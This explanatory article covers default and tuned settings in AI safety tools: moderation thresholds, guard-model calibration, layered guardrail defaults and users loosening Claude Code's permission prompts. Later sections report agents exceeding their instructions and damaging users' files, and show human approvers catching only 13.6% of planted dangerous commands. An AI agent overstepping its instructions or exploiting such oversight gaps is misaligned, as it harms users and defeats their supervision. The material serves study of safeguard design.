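# Default settings in AI safety tools: should a tool be judged as shipped or at its best?

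## What are the default and the best setting of a safety tool?

AI safety tools are programs that developers place around or inside a language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot, to filter out harmful content or change how the model behaves. Almost all of them have settings, such as how suspicious a message must look before the tool blocks it. The default is what the tool uses when the person deploying it specifies nothing. A tuned setting is one that someone has chosen to do best on a stated measure for a given use, with the help of labelled data (examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless). A paper may report a tool's performance at a tuned setting, which can differ a good deal from the performance a company gets when it installs the same tool and keeps the default.

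A moderation service is a hosted filter that scores text or images for harm and may block them. OpenAI offers developers a free one. A guardrail library, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, is software that developers install to check a model's inputs and outputs. A guard model, or refusal classifier, is a model trained to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe so that an application can refuse the unsafe ones. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Researchers also use guard models to score attacks on other models, as Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Reconstructed*, so a guard model's settings can affect published safety results as well as live products. A steering toolkit, such as the open-source *AI Steerability 360* (2026), changes the behaviour of the model itself. One common method adds a vector (a list of numbers representing a trait) to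 the model's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. The steering strength is the number that sets how strongly this vector changes the model's behaviour.

### One message through a filter

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's chatbot where to watch a bullfight. Before the question reaches the model, the company's software sends it to a moderation service, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, such as 0.42 for violence and almost 0 for everything else. A threshold then turns each score into a yes or a no. It is the score above which a classifier's output counts as a detection. At a threshold of 0.5 the question passes, and at 0.3 it counts as violent. The last step is the action, where the software may refuse to answer, send the message to a human reviewer, or make a log entry and continue. scikit-learn's *Tuning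 the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to a widely used machine-learning library, compares the score to a forecast of rain and the later steps to deciding whether to take an umbrella.

The threshold can be in OpenAI's service, in the guardrail library, or in both. The service returns the scores with a true-or-false flag that already applies a threshold. That threshold need not be 0.5. In the forum post *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported that the service had flagged an image for violence at a score of about 0.35. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The guardrail library can supply that policy. An example configuration in NVIDIA's documentation page *OpenAI Moderations API* refuses whenever OpenAI's flag is true and then applies a second threshold set by the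 developer.

With a guard model the score is easy to overlook, because the model simply writes a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, recover a probability from the raw values z that the model assigns to the two words:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

An application that takes the more likely of two words has a threshold of 0.5, even if its developers never thought about one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) describes 0.5 as the usual threshold for such models.

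*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) distinguishes two ways a tool can act on a safety label. "Hard gating" replaces the answer to anything not labelled safe with a fixed refusal, while "soft gating" passes the warning to the model, which still writes its own answer. The same detection can therefore block an entire answer or only change its wording.

### What moving the threshold does

In this invented example, a filter has scored 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful and 900 harmless. The table shows the results at four thresholds.

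| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 | 9 | 45% | 1% | 83% | 0.58 | 93.6% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 18 | 70% | 2% | 80% | 0.74 | 95.2% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 36 | 86% | 4% | 70% | 0.77 | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 81 | 95% | 9% | 54% | 0.69 | 91.4% |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful items that the tool flags: 70 of 100 at a threshold of 0.5. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the tool wrongly flags, here 18 of 900. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, 70 of 88. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean, which Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write in terms of counts:

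F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

At 0.5 this gives 140 / (140 + 18 + 30), or 0.74. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 decisions that are right. It overstates how well a filter works when harm is rare, since a filter that flagged nothing would score 90% on these messages.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and in this example it lowers precision. Each threshold produces a pair of recall and false positive rate, called an operating point, so each row of the table is one operating point of the same filter. Developers sometimes name these points. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a guard that decides whether an AI agent may act alone or must first ask a person. The paper lists an autonomous, a balanced and a conservative point, all obtained by moving one threshold.

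Precision and F1 depend on the share of messages that are harmful as well as on the filter. If only 10 messages in 1,000 were harmful, and the filter at 0.5 kept its recall of 70% and its false positive rate of 2%, it would catch 7 harmful messages and wrongly flag about 20 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 80% to about 26%. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision in a product whose users mostly ask harmless questions.

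A tool's operating point can also change while its threshold stays fixed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half; in the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably harmful prompts score above harmless ones regardless of threshold, never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking it alone would barely have shown the problem. OpenAI similarly warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

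Measures that average over thresholds do not show how a tool performs at its default setting, even when the vendor publishes them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These figures describe how well the scores separate harmful content from other content, but a developer cannot use them to work out how much harmful content the built-in flag misses.

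### Why a tool has many best settings

In the invented example, the best of the four settings depends on the criterion. A setting of 0.5 gives the highest accuracy, and 0.3 gives the highest F1. Someone who wants recall above all would choose 0.1, and someone who can tolerate at most 1% false alarms would have to choose 0.8.

The choice becomes less arbitrary once somebody puts a cost on each kind of error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general argument. Suppose that a message has probability p of being harmful and that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, and letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. The two are equal at

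threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

and above that value flagging is cheaper. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 0.09. In the table, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10, the total is 131 at a threshold of 0.1 and 318 at 0.5. If instead a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, as it might be for a tool that crime novelists use, the formula gives 0.8. One consequence is that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment which is probably legitimate.

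A threshold of 0.5 is optimal only where both kinds of error are equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy relies on this assumption, which they argue rarely holds in practice. F1 relies on a different one. Lipton and colleagues proved that, when scores are true probabilities, the threshold that gives the maximum F1 equals half of that maximum. This threshold can never exceed 0.5, and is about 0.39 in the invented example. They also found that if a classifier gives every message the same score, flagging everything maximises expected F1, though few people running a chatbot would call that its best setting.

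These formulas need calibrated scores. If a classifier is calibrated, then about 70% of the messages it scores at 0.7, for example, are harmful. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Liu and colleagues measured nine guard models on twelve datasets in 2024 and found them overconfident, with many predictions above 90% confidence. The lowest average errors were 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and an error above 10% usually counts as poor. Newer models may do better. Lek and colleagues report an error of 8.75% for their own guard model and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, on different tests.

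If a model is badly calibrated, a developer cannot rely on Elkan's formula to calculate the best threshold from the costs. The developer instead needs to try different thresholds on labelled examples from the intended use and keep the one with the lowest total cost. scikit-learn's guide warns against doing this on the data that trained the classifier, because the threshold may then fit quirks of that data. In the guide's insurance example, the tuned threshold is around 0.02, while the library's default is 0.5.

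Steering toolkits have no threshold of this kind, but their users must similarly choose a steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that practitioners do this by ad hoc tuning, and that too little strength leaves behaviour unchanged while too much can degrade the model's performance.

### Five things that have a default

A safety tool has at least four defaults besides its threshold, and any of them can matter more, though the threshold gets most of the attention. The most basic is whether the check runs at all. Microsoft applies a content filter to nearly all models on its AI platform unless a customer changes it, whereas Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists "off" as the default for the adjustable filters of recent Gemini models.

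The next setting is the threshold, which many products present as a named level instead of a number. These names can be misleading. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), the "mild" filter replaces answers whose probability of harm is at least 0.5, while the "strict" filter replaces only those at 0.8 or above, so "strict" blocks less. Microsoft's guardrail documentation calls its Low level the least restrictive, although it also describes that level as flagging everything of low severity or above. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), Qwen3Guard sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its strict and loose modes differ only in whether "controversial" counts as unsafe.

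A third default is coverage, meaning the categories of harm and the languages that the tool handles. Microsoft trained and tested its four main text categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) in eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. Several of OpenAI's categories, including harassment and hate, work on text only, so an image sent without text scores 0 for them. A developer who did not know this could think the tool had checked the image for harassment and hate and found none.

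Tools also have a default for what happens when they detect a problem. Some block, and others only attach a label and leave any further action to the application. Google Cloud's agent builder offers a fixed reply, a handover to another agent, or a newly generated response for which Google supplies default instructions.

Finally, a tool needs some behaviour for when its check breaks or can't be reached. A tool fails open if it lets content through in that case. On Microsoft's platform, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the reply includes an error message that the application has to look for. OpenAI's service can return an error instead of scores when it moderates a generated answer, and an application that never checks for the error may also fail open. The choice of threshold has no effect during the outage.

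### Who sets the default

Several parties choose these settings in layers, starting with the model maker. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, which it has since reorganised, combines fixed rules with defaults that developers or users can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example of each. The model should generally insult a user who asks to be roasted, despite a default against abuse, but a fixed rule bars it from helping with a bomb. A cloud platform may add its own filter around the model, and a software framework may add further settings. The company that deploys the product may change any of these, and the end user may control a few settings too.

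The default can differ between services that offer the same model. Google's *Understand and use safety settings*, a guide for app developers who use Gemini through Firebase, lists the default as blocking content with a medium or high probability of harm. Google Cloud's page lists it as "off", though one of the two pages may be out of date.

A later layer can also replace an earlier one without any visible sign. On Microsoft's platform, an agent (a model that can call other software) inherits its model's guardrail until someone assigns it another, which then "fully overrides" the model's. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail checks for violence at the High level. The agent's guardrail checks user messages and final answers at Low, and doesn't check calls to outside tools or their results for violence at all. The model's setting stays at High, so a developer who looked only there would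 have no reason to suspect a gap.

Developers cannot freely change every setting. Administrators on the same platform can require minimum guardrail controls for model deployments across a subscription, and customers need Microsoft's approval to turn some filters off. But Microsoft also tells developers to fit guardrails to each agent and not to apply them "as a single default", which assumes that someone at the deploying company will configure them.

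How much of what safety tools do in practice comes from their default settings, and how much would tuning add? Should a buyer or researcher compare two tools at their default settings or at the best settings anyone can find?

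## How often do people change default settings?

Direct counts of who changes which setting are scarce for AI safety tools, but better records exist for other software. Researchers have read the configuration files of thousands of servers, and social media companies have told the US Senate some of what their teenage users do. Two quantities in these records are easy to confuse. The default share is the fraction of users, or of traffic, that runs at the default. The default effect is how many more people end up with a setting when it comes switched on than when they have to switch it on themselves. If 95% of people keep a setting that 94% would have switched on themselves, the default share is 95% and the default effect is one percentage point.

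### Administrators and developers

The fullest count concerns system administrators. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, obtained the settings of all the many thousands of customers running one version of a commercial storage system. The maker's support system had recorded these settings weekly for a year and a half. The researchers checked their findings from the storage data against 168 configuration files for the web server Apache and 260 for the database MySQL, which people had posted on forums and mailing lists. Many of those people were asking for help, so their files may not be typical. The error reports in the study also covered Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets. The researchers counted a setting as changed if its value differed from the default.

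| System | Settings studied | Settings that over half of users changed | Settings that under 1% of users changed | Errors where the user wrongly kept a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage system | 412 | 25 (6.1%) | 223 (54.1%) | 94 of 207 (45.4%) |
| Apache | 90 | 15 (16.7%) | 28 (31.1%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| MySQL | 221 | 22 (10.0%) | 110 (49.8%) | 24 of 45 (53.3%) |
| Hadoop | not counted | not counted | not counted | 12 of 40 (30.0%) |

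How often people change default settings depends on whether one counts people or settings. More than 90% of storage customers had changed ten of the 412 settings, and many settings of this kind hold facts about the installation that the maker could not know in advance. But for over half of the settings, fewer than 1% of customers had changed the default, and for 96 of those, nobody had.

Administrators mostly changed settings whose effect they could see, such as the one that turns on a backup service. They rarely changed settings that govern the software's internals, such as cache block size. When they changed a numeric setting, they used little of its range. For 47.4% of the storage system's numeric settings, the customers who changed the default chose no more than five different values between them. Some settings exist only because the developers could not decide on a value. Hadoop's developers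 added one because "we are not sure what is a good choice", and Xu and colleagues found no sign that anyone had ever used it.

People may leave a setting alone because the default suits them. To see how often it does not, the researchers reviewed 620 configuration problems that users had reported. They classed 363 as outright errors and could see the user's settings in 332 of those. In 137 of the 332 (about 41%), the user had kept a default that did not fit the installation. One Hadoop user lost data on a dozen machines because the default location for stored files was a temporary directory, whose contents disappeared when the machines restarted.

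These percentages are shares of errors, not the chance that a kept default is wrong. Since most settings sit at their default most of the time, defaults would turn up in many error reports even if nearly all of them were sound. The researchers also found that almost all the wrongly kept defaults involved settings that more than 5% of users change. Most of these errors therefore came from settings that differ between installations, and few came from obscure settings that users rarely change.

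Static analysis tools are a closer match for a safety filter than a storage system is. They scan source code for likely defects and issue warnings, many of them false alarms, and developers can switch individual checks on or off. Beller, Bholanath and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis*, examined nine such tools in a population of more than 168,000 open-source projects. Most configurations departed from the default, but only slightly. Hardly any added custom checks, and only a very small set of the default checks had been widely altered. Most configurations never changed after they were introduced, and the changes that did occur tended to come within a day. Developers who configure such a tool seem to do so once, at the start. The researchers worked from configuration files, so they may have missed projects that ran a tool without one. If so, defaults are more common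 than the data suggest.

### How makers revise their defaults

People who keep a default rely on the tool's maker to choose it well and to correct it if it turns out to be a poor choice. In *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2021) read 1,178 configuration-related code changes made from June 2017 to December 2019 in HDFS, HBase, Spark and Cassandra, four open-source systems for storing or processing data on many machines. Developers changed 81 default values in that period. Together, the four systems have about 1,440 documented settings.

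Developers made 50 of the 81 changes in response to user reports and 31 on their own initiative. Of the 50, 25 followed failures or performance problems (about three in ten of all the changes), 19 fixed a mismatch between the default and the manual, and 6 worked around bugs. Ten of the 31 voluntary changes turned on a feature that had been off, in one case because the developers had run it in production for a while without trouble.

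The way developers picked new values is less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues read the public discussions of 32 changes to numeric defaults and found systematic testing mentioned for only 9. For 10 others, developers had adjusted the old value to fix a production failure, often without much confidence in the new one. "I'm thinking something like 3000 or 5000 would be safer", one wrote. For the other 13, the discussions contained no information about how the value was chosen. Even after benchmarking one default under several workloads, HBase's developers changed it three more times.

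A default in mature, widely used software can therefore be a rough guess that no one has revisited because it has not yet caused enough trouble. The same may be true of moderation thresholds, but vendors seldom publish how they chose them.

### Protective settings for teenagers

According to Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, 97% of US teenagers aged 13 to 15 have stayed within the default restrictions of Instagram's Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact them and what content they see. But under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen any of these settings. The 97% includes teenagers who never looked at the settings, teenagers who like them, and some who asked for a change and were refused, and the figure doesn't show how many are in each group.

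The same difficulty affects a newer figure. In October 2025 Meta placed teenagers in four countries in a content setting modelled on films rated 13+. Meta reports in *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) that nine in ten had remained in it by June 2026. But everyone under 18 needs a parent's permission to leave the setting. According to Meta's guide for families, parents can give that permission only if they have enabled supervision, a separate feature that few families used in the past.

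Two older figures come from defaults that most teenagers could undo on their own. Meta (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that 99% of teenagers it had placed in the "less" setting for sensitive content were still there a year later. At the time, only under-16s with supervision needed a parent's approval to leave it. Meta's *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021) reports that when the company tested private accounts as the default for new young users, eight in ten accepted the default rather than choosing a public account.

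So almost everyone may keep a default even when they are free to change it. The gap between 99% and 80% may come from where the choice appears. New users saw the private-account setting while signing up, when they were already making decisions, whereas a teenager who wants more sensitive content in search results has to know that a setting controls this and then find it. The settings also matter to teenagers in different ways, since a private account immediately and visibly limits a young creator's audience. Neither figure measures how much the default itself changed what people chose. Instagram used to ask young people to choose between public and private, but Meta's announcement does not give the share who chose private then.

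In early 2024, Senator Richard Durbin asked five companies how many of their users under 18 had changed their default settings in 2023, and only Discord gave a number. Its *Questions for the Record* (2024) reports about 278,000 monthly users in the United States. *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools* (NBC News, 2024) reports that Discord had about 2.7 million monthly US users under 18, which makes the share roughly 10%. That share includes anyone who changed any privacy setting at any point in the year, whether they tightened or loosened it. It doesn't cover protections that Discord does not let minors turn off, such as the filter that blurs sensitive images.

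The other four answers show how little public information there is. In *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024), Snap says "We do not possess this data" about how many people had changed their defaults, although under-18s on Snapchat could do so without a parent. X promises to look into it in *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024). TikTok (2024) listed its defaults but not how many people changed them, and Meta replied that a large majority keep theirs.

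The fact that people keep a default also doesn't show whether it protects anyone. A 2025 assessment by the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy and others judged most of Instagram's restrictions and safety features for teenagers ineffective, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*. Meta called the assessment misleading, according to TribLive. A later test that Meta commissioned from the firm Alice found that teenagers in the default setting saw 68% less mature content than on a competitor's service.

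### Protection that people have to switch on

Parental supervision, by contrast, is off until a family sets it up. The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* (January 2024), as quoted by Social Media Today, cites people familiar with the matter who said that under 10% of Instagram teenagers had supervision by the end of 2022. Only a single-digit percentage of the parents who used it had adjusted their children's settings, and the rest left the defaults in place. Together, these figures mean that parents had changed the settings of fewer than 1 in 100 Instagram teenagers.

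Snapchat's figure is even lower, at 0.7%. Snap reported about 400,000 teenagers linked to a parent, out of 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17. Science News Explores' *U.S. lawmakers look for ways to protect kids on social media* compares the same 400,000 with 20 million teenagers, apparently the US total, which would be 2%. On Discord, 15,500 teenagers had a linked parent, under 1% of its young US users, though the tool was only about half a year old.

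Surveys give much higher numbers than the companies' logs. In one that Snapchat commissioned, 57% of Australian parents were not using parental controls on any app or platform, so at most 43% were. Gosby (2025), in *Majority of Australian parents don't use parental controls*, reports that 82% knew such controls existed. These answers don't contradict the logs, because the survey asked about all platforms together and parents may remember or report being more vigilant than they were. They are still a reason to avoid using surveys to estimate how many people keep default settings.

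The gap of 80 or 90 percentage points between the two kinds of figure can't be attributed to defaults alone, because the figures describe different features. Supervision requires two people and two accounts, and it lets a parent see part of what a teenager does, which many families may not want. Ipsos (2023) asked parents who did not use such tools for their reasons. Most (60%) trusted their children to make good decisions, so for them not using the tools was something like a decision. Other reasons included not knowing about the tools (29%) and thinking them ineffective (13%).

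Two-factor login gives a better comparison because it has been both optional and on by default. It asks for proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone. While it was optional, few people turned it on. In 2018 the Google engineer Grzegorz Milka told a security conference that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it, and Twitter reported 2.3% for the second half of 2020. In 2021 Google began automatically enrolling people whose accounts already had suitable recovery details. By February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people and made two-factor login compulsory for 2 million YouTube creators. Google reported that account compromises among these users fell by half.

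That last figure measures an outcome, unlike any of the figures for Teen Accounts, but it comes from the company that ran the programme. Automatic enrolment began with accounts that were ready for it, and the creators had no choice, so the halving does not isolate the effect of a default that people could refuse. Even so, no publicity campaign for two-factor login had come close to adding 150 million people in a few months.

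### Why people stay with a default

Psychologists usually give three explanations for why people keep defaults. The first is effort, since changing a setting means finding it and working out what to choose, while keeping it takes no effort. The second is that people may read a default as a recommendation from someone who knows more than they do. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, found that people do draw this inference, and that those who set defaults tend to pick what they favour. The third is that the default becomes a reference point, so people judge an alternative by what they would gain or lose by switching, and losses usually weigh more. A developer considering raising a filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 may focus on the harmful messages that would newly get through, while one considering lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 may focus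 on the harmless messages that would newly be blocked.

An experiment by Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, suggests that physical effort doesn't fully explain why people keep defaults. They asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors, and switching from the default took one click. When the form presented people as non-donors who could opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When it presented them as donors who could opt out, 82% remained donors. When people had to choose with no default, 79% chose to donate. Compared with no default, the opt-out default raised the share of donors by only 3 points, while the opt-in default lowered it by 37. Compared with the opt-in default, the opt-out default raised the share by 40 points, so the 82% figure alone doesn't show how large the default's effect was.

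Other people keep the default for more ordinary reasons. Some do not know that the setting exists, like 29% of the parents in the Ipsos survey, and some look at it and agree with it. Xu and colleagues add that many administrators do not understand what a setting does, so they lack the confidence to change it on a system that is running well. For them, the effort is in finding out what to choose, which a better menu would not remove.

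### How large the effect is

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Under a standard conversion for yes-or-no choices, this means that if 50% of people would pick an option when it is not the default, about 77% would end up with it when it is. Results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that a default backfired. Defaults had larger effects where people saw them as conveying advice or as reflecting the status quo, which fits the second and third explanations above.

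An average of published studies is too high if studies that found nothing tend to stay unpublished. This problem led to a dispute in 2022 over nudges, which are changes to how people encounter a choice, such as defaults, reminders and clearer labels. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43 for all nudges and about 0.62 for defaults. They saw signs of moderate publication bias but still judged nudging effective.

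In their reply, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data. They fitted many statistical models with different assumptions about how journals select results, and gave more weight to models that better explained the pattern of published findings. If significant results cluster just past the usual significance cut-off and small studies report the biggest effects, models that assume heavy selection get more weight and the corrected estimate falls. The average effect for all nudges fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14.

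The reply is much less damning for defaults than its title suggests. It grouped them with other interventions that alter the structure of a choice, such as making an option easier to reach or changing the range of options. The corrected estimate for that category was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence favoured neither an effect nor its absence. In the conversion used above, 0.12 would move an even split only to about 55%, and 0.43 would move it to about 69%. The corrected estimates for the two other categories, information and assistance, were close to zero.

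The effect of 0.68 is therefore probably too high as a forecast for a new setting, though nobody has established by how much. The two reviews also averaged over very different situations, and Maier and colleagues found strong signs that effects vary between studies, so some effects could be large even if the average is low. Google's enrolment figures and Meta's retention figures were not subject to the selection that worries Maier and colleagues, but companies also choose which numbers to publish.

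### What carries over to developers of AI applications

A developer who adds a moderation service to a chatbot is more like the users of static analysis tools than like a teenager on Instagram. If so, most developers will configure the tool once, adjust a few settings whose effect they can see, such as which categories of harm to check and whether a detection blocks the message, and leave the rest. A numeric threshold looks more like the internal settings that the administrators in Xu's study avoided. Changing it takes a minute, but finding out whether 0.3 would work better than 0.5 requires labelled examples from the product, which a small team may not have. This is an inference from other software, and a vendor with access to its own logs could check it in an afternoon.

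Zhang and colleagues found that most changes to defaults followed somebody's report, and the same is probably true of safety filters. But a filter's two kinds of error are not equally likely to be reported. A customer whose harmless question is refused may complain the same day, while a harmful message that gets through produces no error, and perhaps nobody at the company ever reads it. Developers will therefore probably correct a default that blocks too much sooner than one that misses too much. Similarly, constant permission requests from a coding agent give its users a reason to turn them off.

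A default's implied recommendation may strongly influence developers who know little about content moderation and assume that the vendor tested the setting on traffic like theirs. OpenAI's advice to treat its scores as signals for a developer's own policy should weaken that assumption, at least among those who read the documentation. The default's effect as a reference point is harder to predict. Someone installing a new tool has no earlier behaviour to lose, but once the product is live, any change of threshold will block some messages that used to pass or allow some that used to be blocked, and someone will be held responsible for the change.

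Much of the remaining evidence does not apply to AI safety tools. The storage system had 412 settings, and customers hardly ever changed 54.1% of them. A moderation service may have a dozen, so each can get more attention, and the storage figure is not a reliable estimate of how often people change guardrail settings. Teenagers have a motive to loosen settings that restrict them, whereas a developer's filter restricts other people, and the company may face legal or commercial trouble if the filter fails. AI safety tools also have no close counterpart to parental locks, although an administrator on Microsoft's platform can impose minimum controls.

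A developer's choice of settings also applies to everyone who uses the product, so the share of deployments that keep the default can differ greatly from the share of traffic that passes through it. Suppose that 100 companies use a filter and 95 of them keep its default, but the five that tune it are large and handle 80% of all messages. The default is then used by 95% of companies but applies to only 20% of traffic. The share of companies is the relevant figure for judging how carefully developers work, and the share of traffic is the better guide to how many people encounter the default filter. The studies of administrators and programmers counted installations and projects, so they don't measure the share of traffic.

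## When do users turn a strict safety default off?

Most server administrators and Instagram teenagers kept their default settings, often out of inertia, but many users of Claude Code changed theirs. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the strict original default required the user to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The company called this "a safe default", but it meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

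Users could loosen the default by clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt, writing a rule that allowed certain commands, or bypassing permission checks altogether. Anthropic advised against bypassing the checks outside isolated environments.

### What users did with the prompts

The fullest usage figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
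|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected when the agent presented one for approval | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

A rule can allow only the command that runs a project's tests, but most of these rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run almost any program. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

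These figures imply that at most 75% of interactive sessions began in the original default. The true share is probably lower, because users could also start in other modes, such as one that accepts file edits without asking. Many sessions that began in the default also had rules that removed some of the prompts. The 62% counts people who loosened the default at least once, so it can't be compared directly with the 25%, which counts sessions.

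Experienced users loosened the default more than new users did. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Part of this difference may reflect who keeps using the tool rather than a change in users' habits. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. Interrupting 9% of steps may be enough if users notice the right moments, but the study's figures don't show whether they do.

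Some people who turned the prompts off probably had other protection in place. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 82.2% were more willing to grant a permission request if the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Bypassing every check is much less risky in a disposable virtual machine than on a laptop that stores passwords, but Anthropic's 25% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

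### Prompts that people keep but stop reading

A strict default can also fail when nobody changes it. The prompt still appears, but the user approves it out of habit, and the settings don't show that this is happening. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated stimulus habituation, and in software security it is usually called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify it as a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

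Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign of habituation. The rate alone doesn't prove it, because if 97% of the requested commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. The 39% rejection rate for plans is better evidence, since it shows that users do reject some requests. But a plan gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer a different design rather than because they see a danger.

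Independent surveys are consistent with the company's figures. Of the 107 people who answered questions from Salerno and colleagues about permission requests, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. But 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission.

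Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. 64% often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. The participants were volunteers reporting their own behaviour, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern, which gives no sign that being careful or well informed prevents this.

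People may even ask for prompts that they later approve without much thought. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its instructions. Salerno and colleagues report that participants who could set standing rules in advance chose "ask" for most of them, which put off the decisions until the agent was running. Their rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model, and participants explicitly approved most of the overreach themselves.

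*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The content of the prompts is also part of the problem. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, so even a careful reader could not have judged it. The collection doesn't count sessions where automatic approval caused no trouble, so it can't show how risky the setting is.

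### How much manual approval catches

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment to measure how well manual approval works. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. A second model that automatically reviews the agent's actions blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to about 90%, because the testers caught just six commands that the model allowed.

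The testers caught the dangerous prompt about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. But people who click quickly are also more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random.

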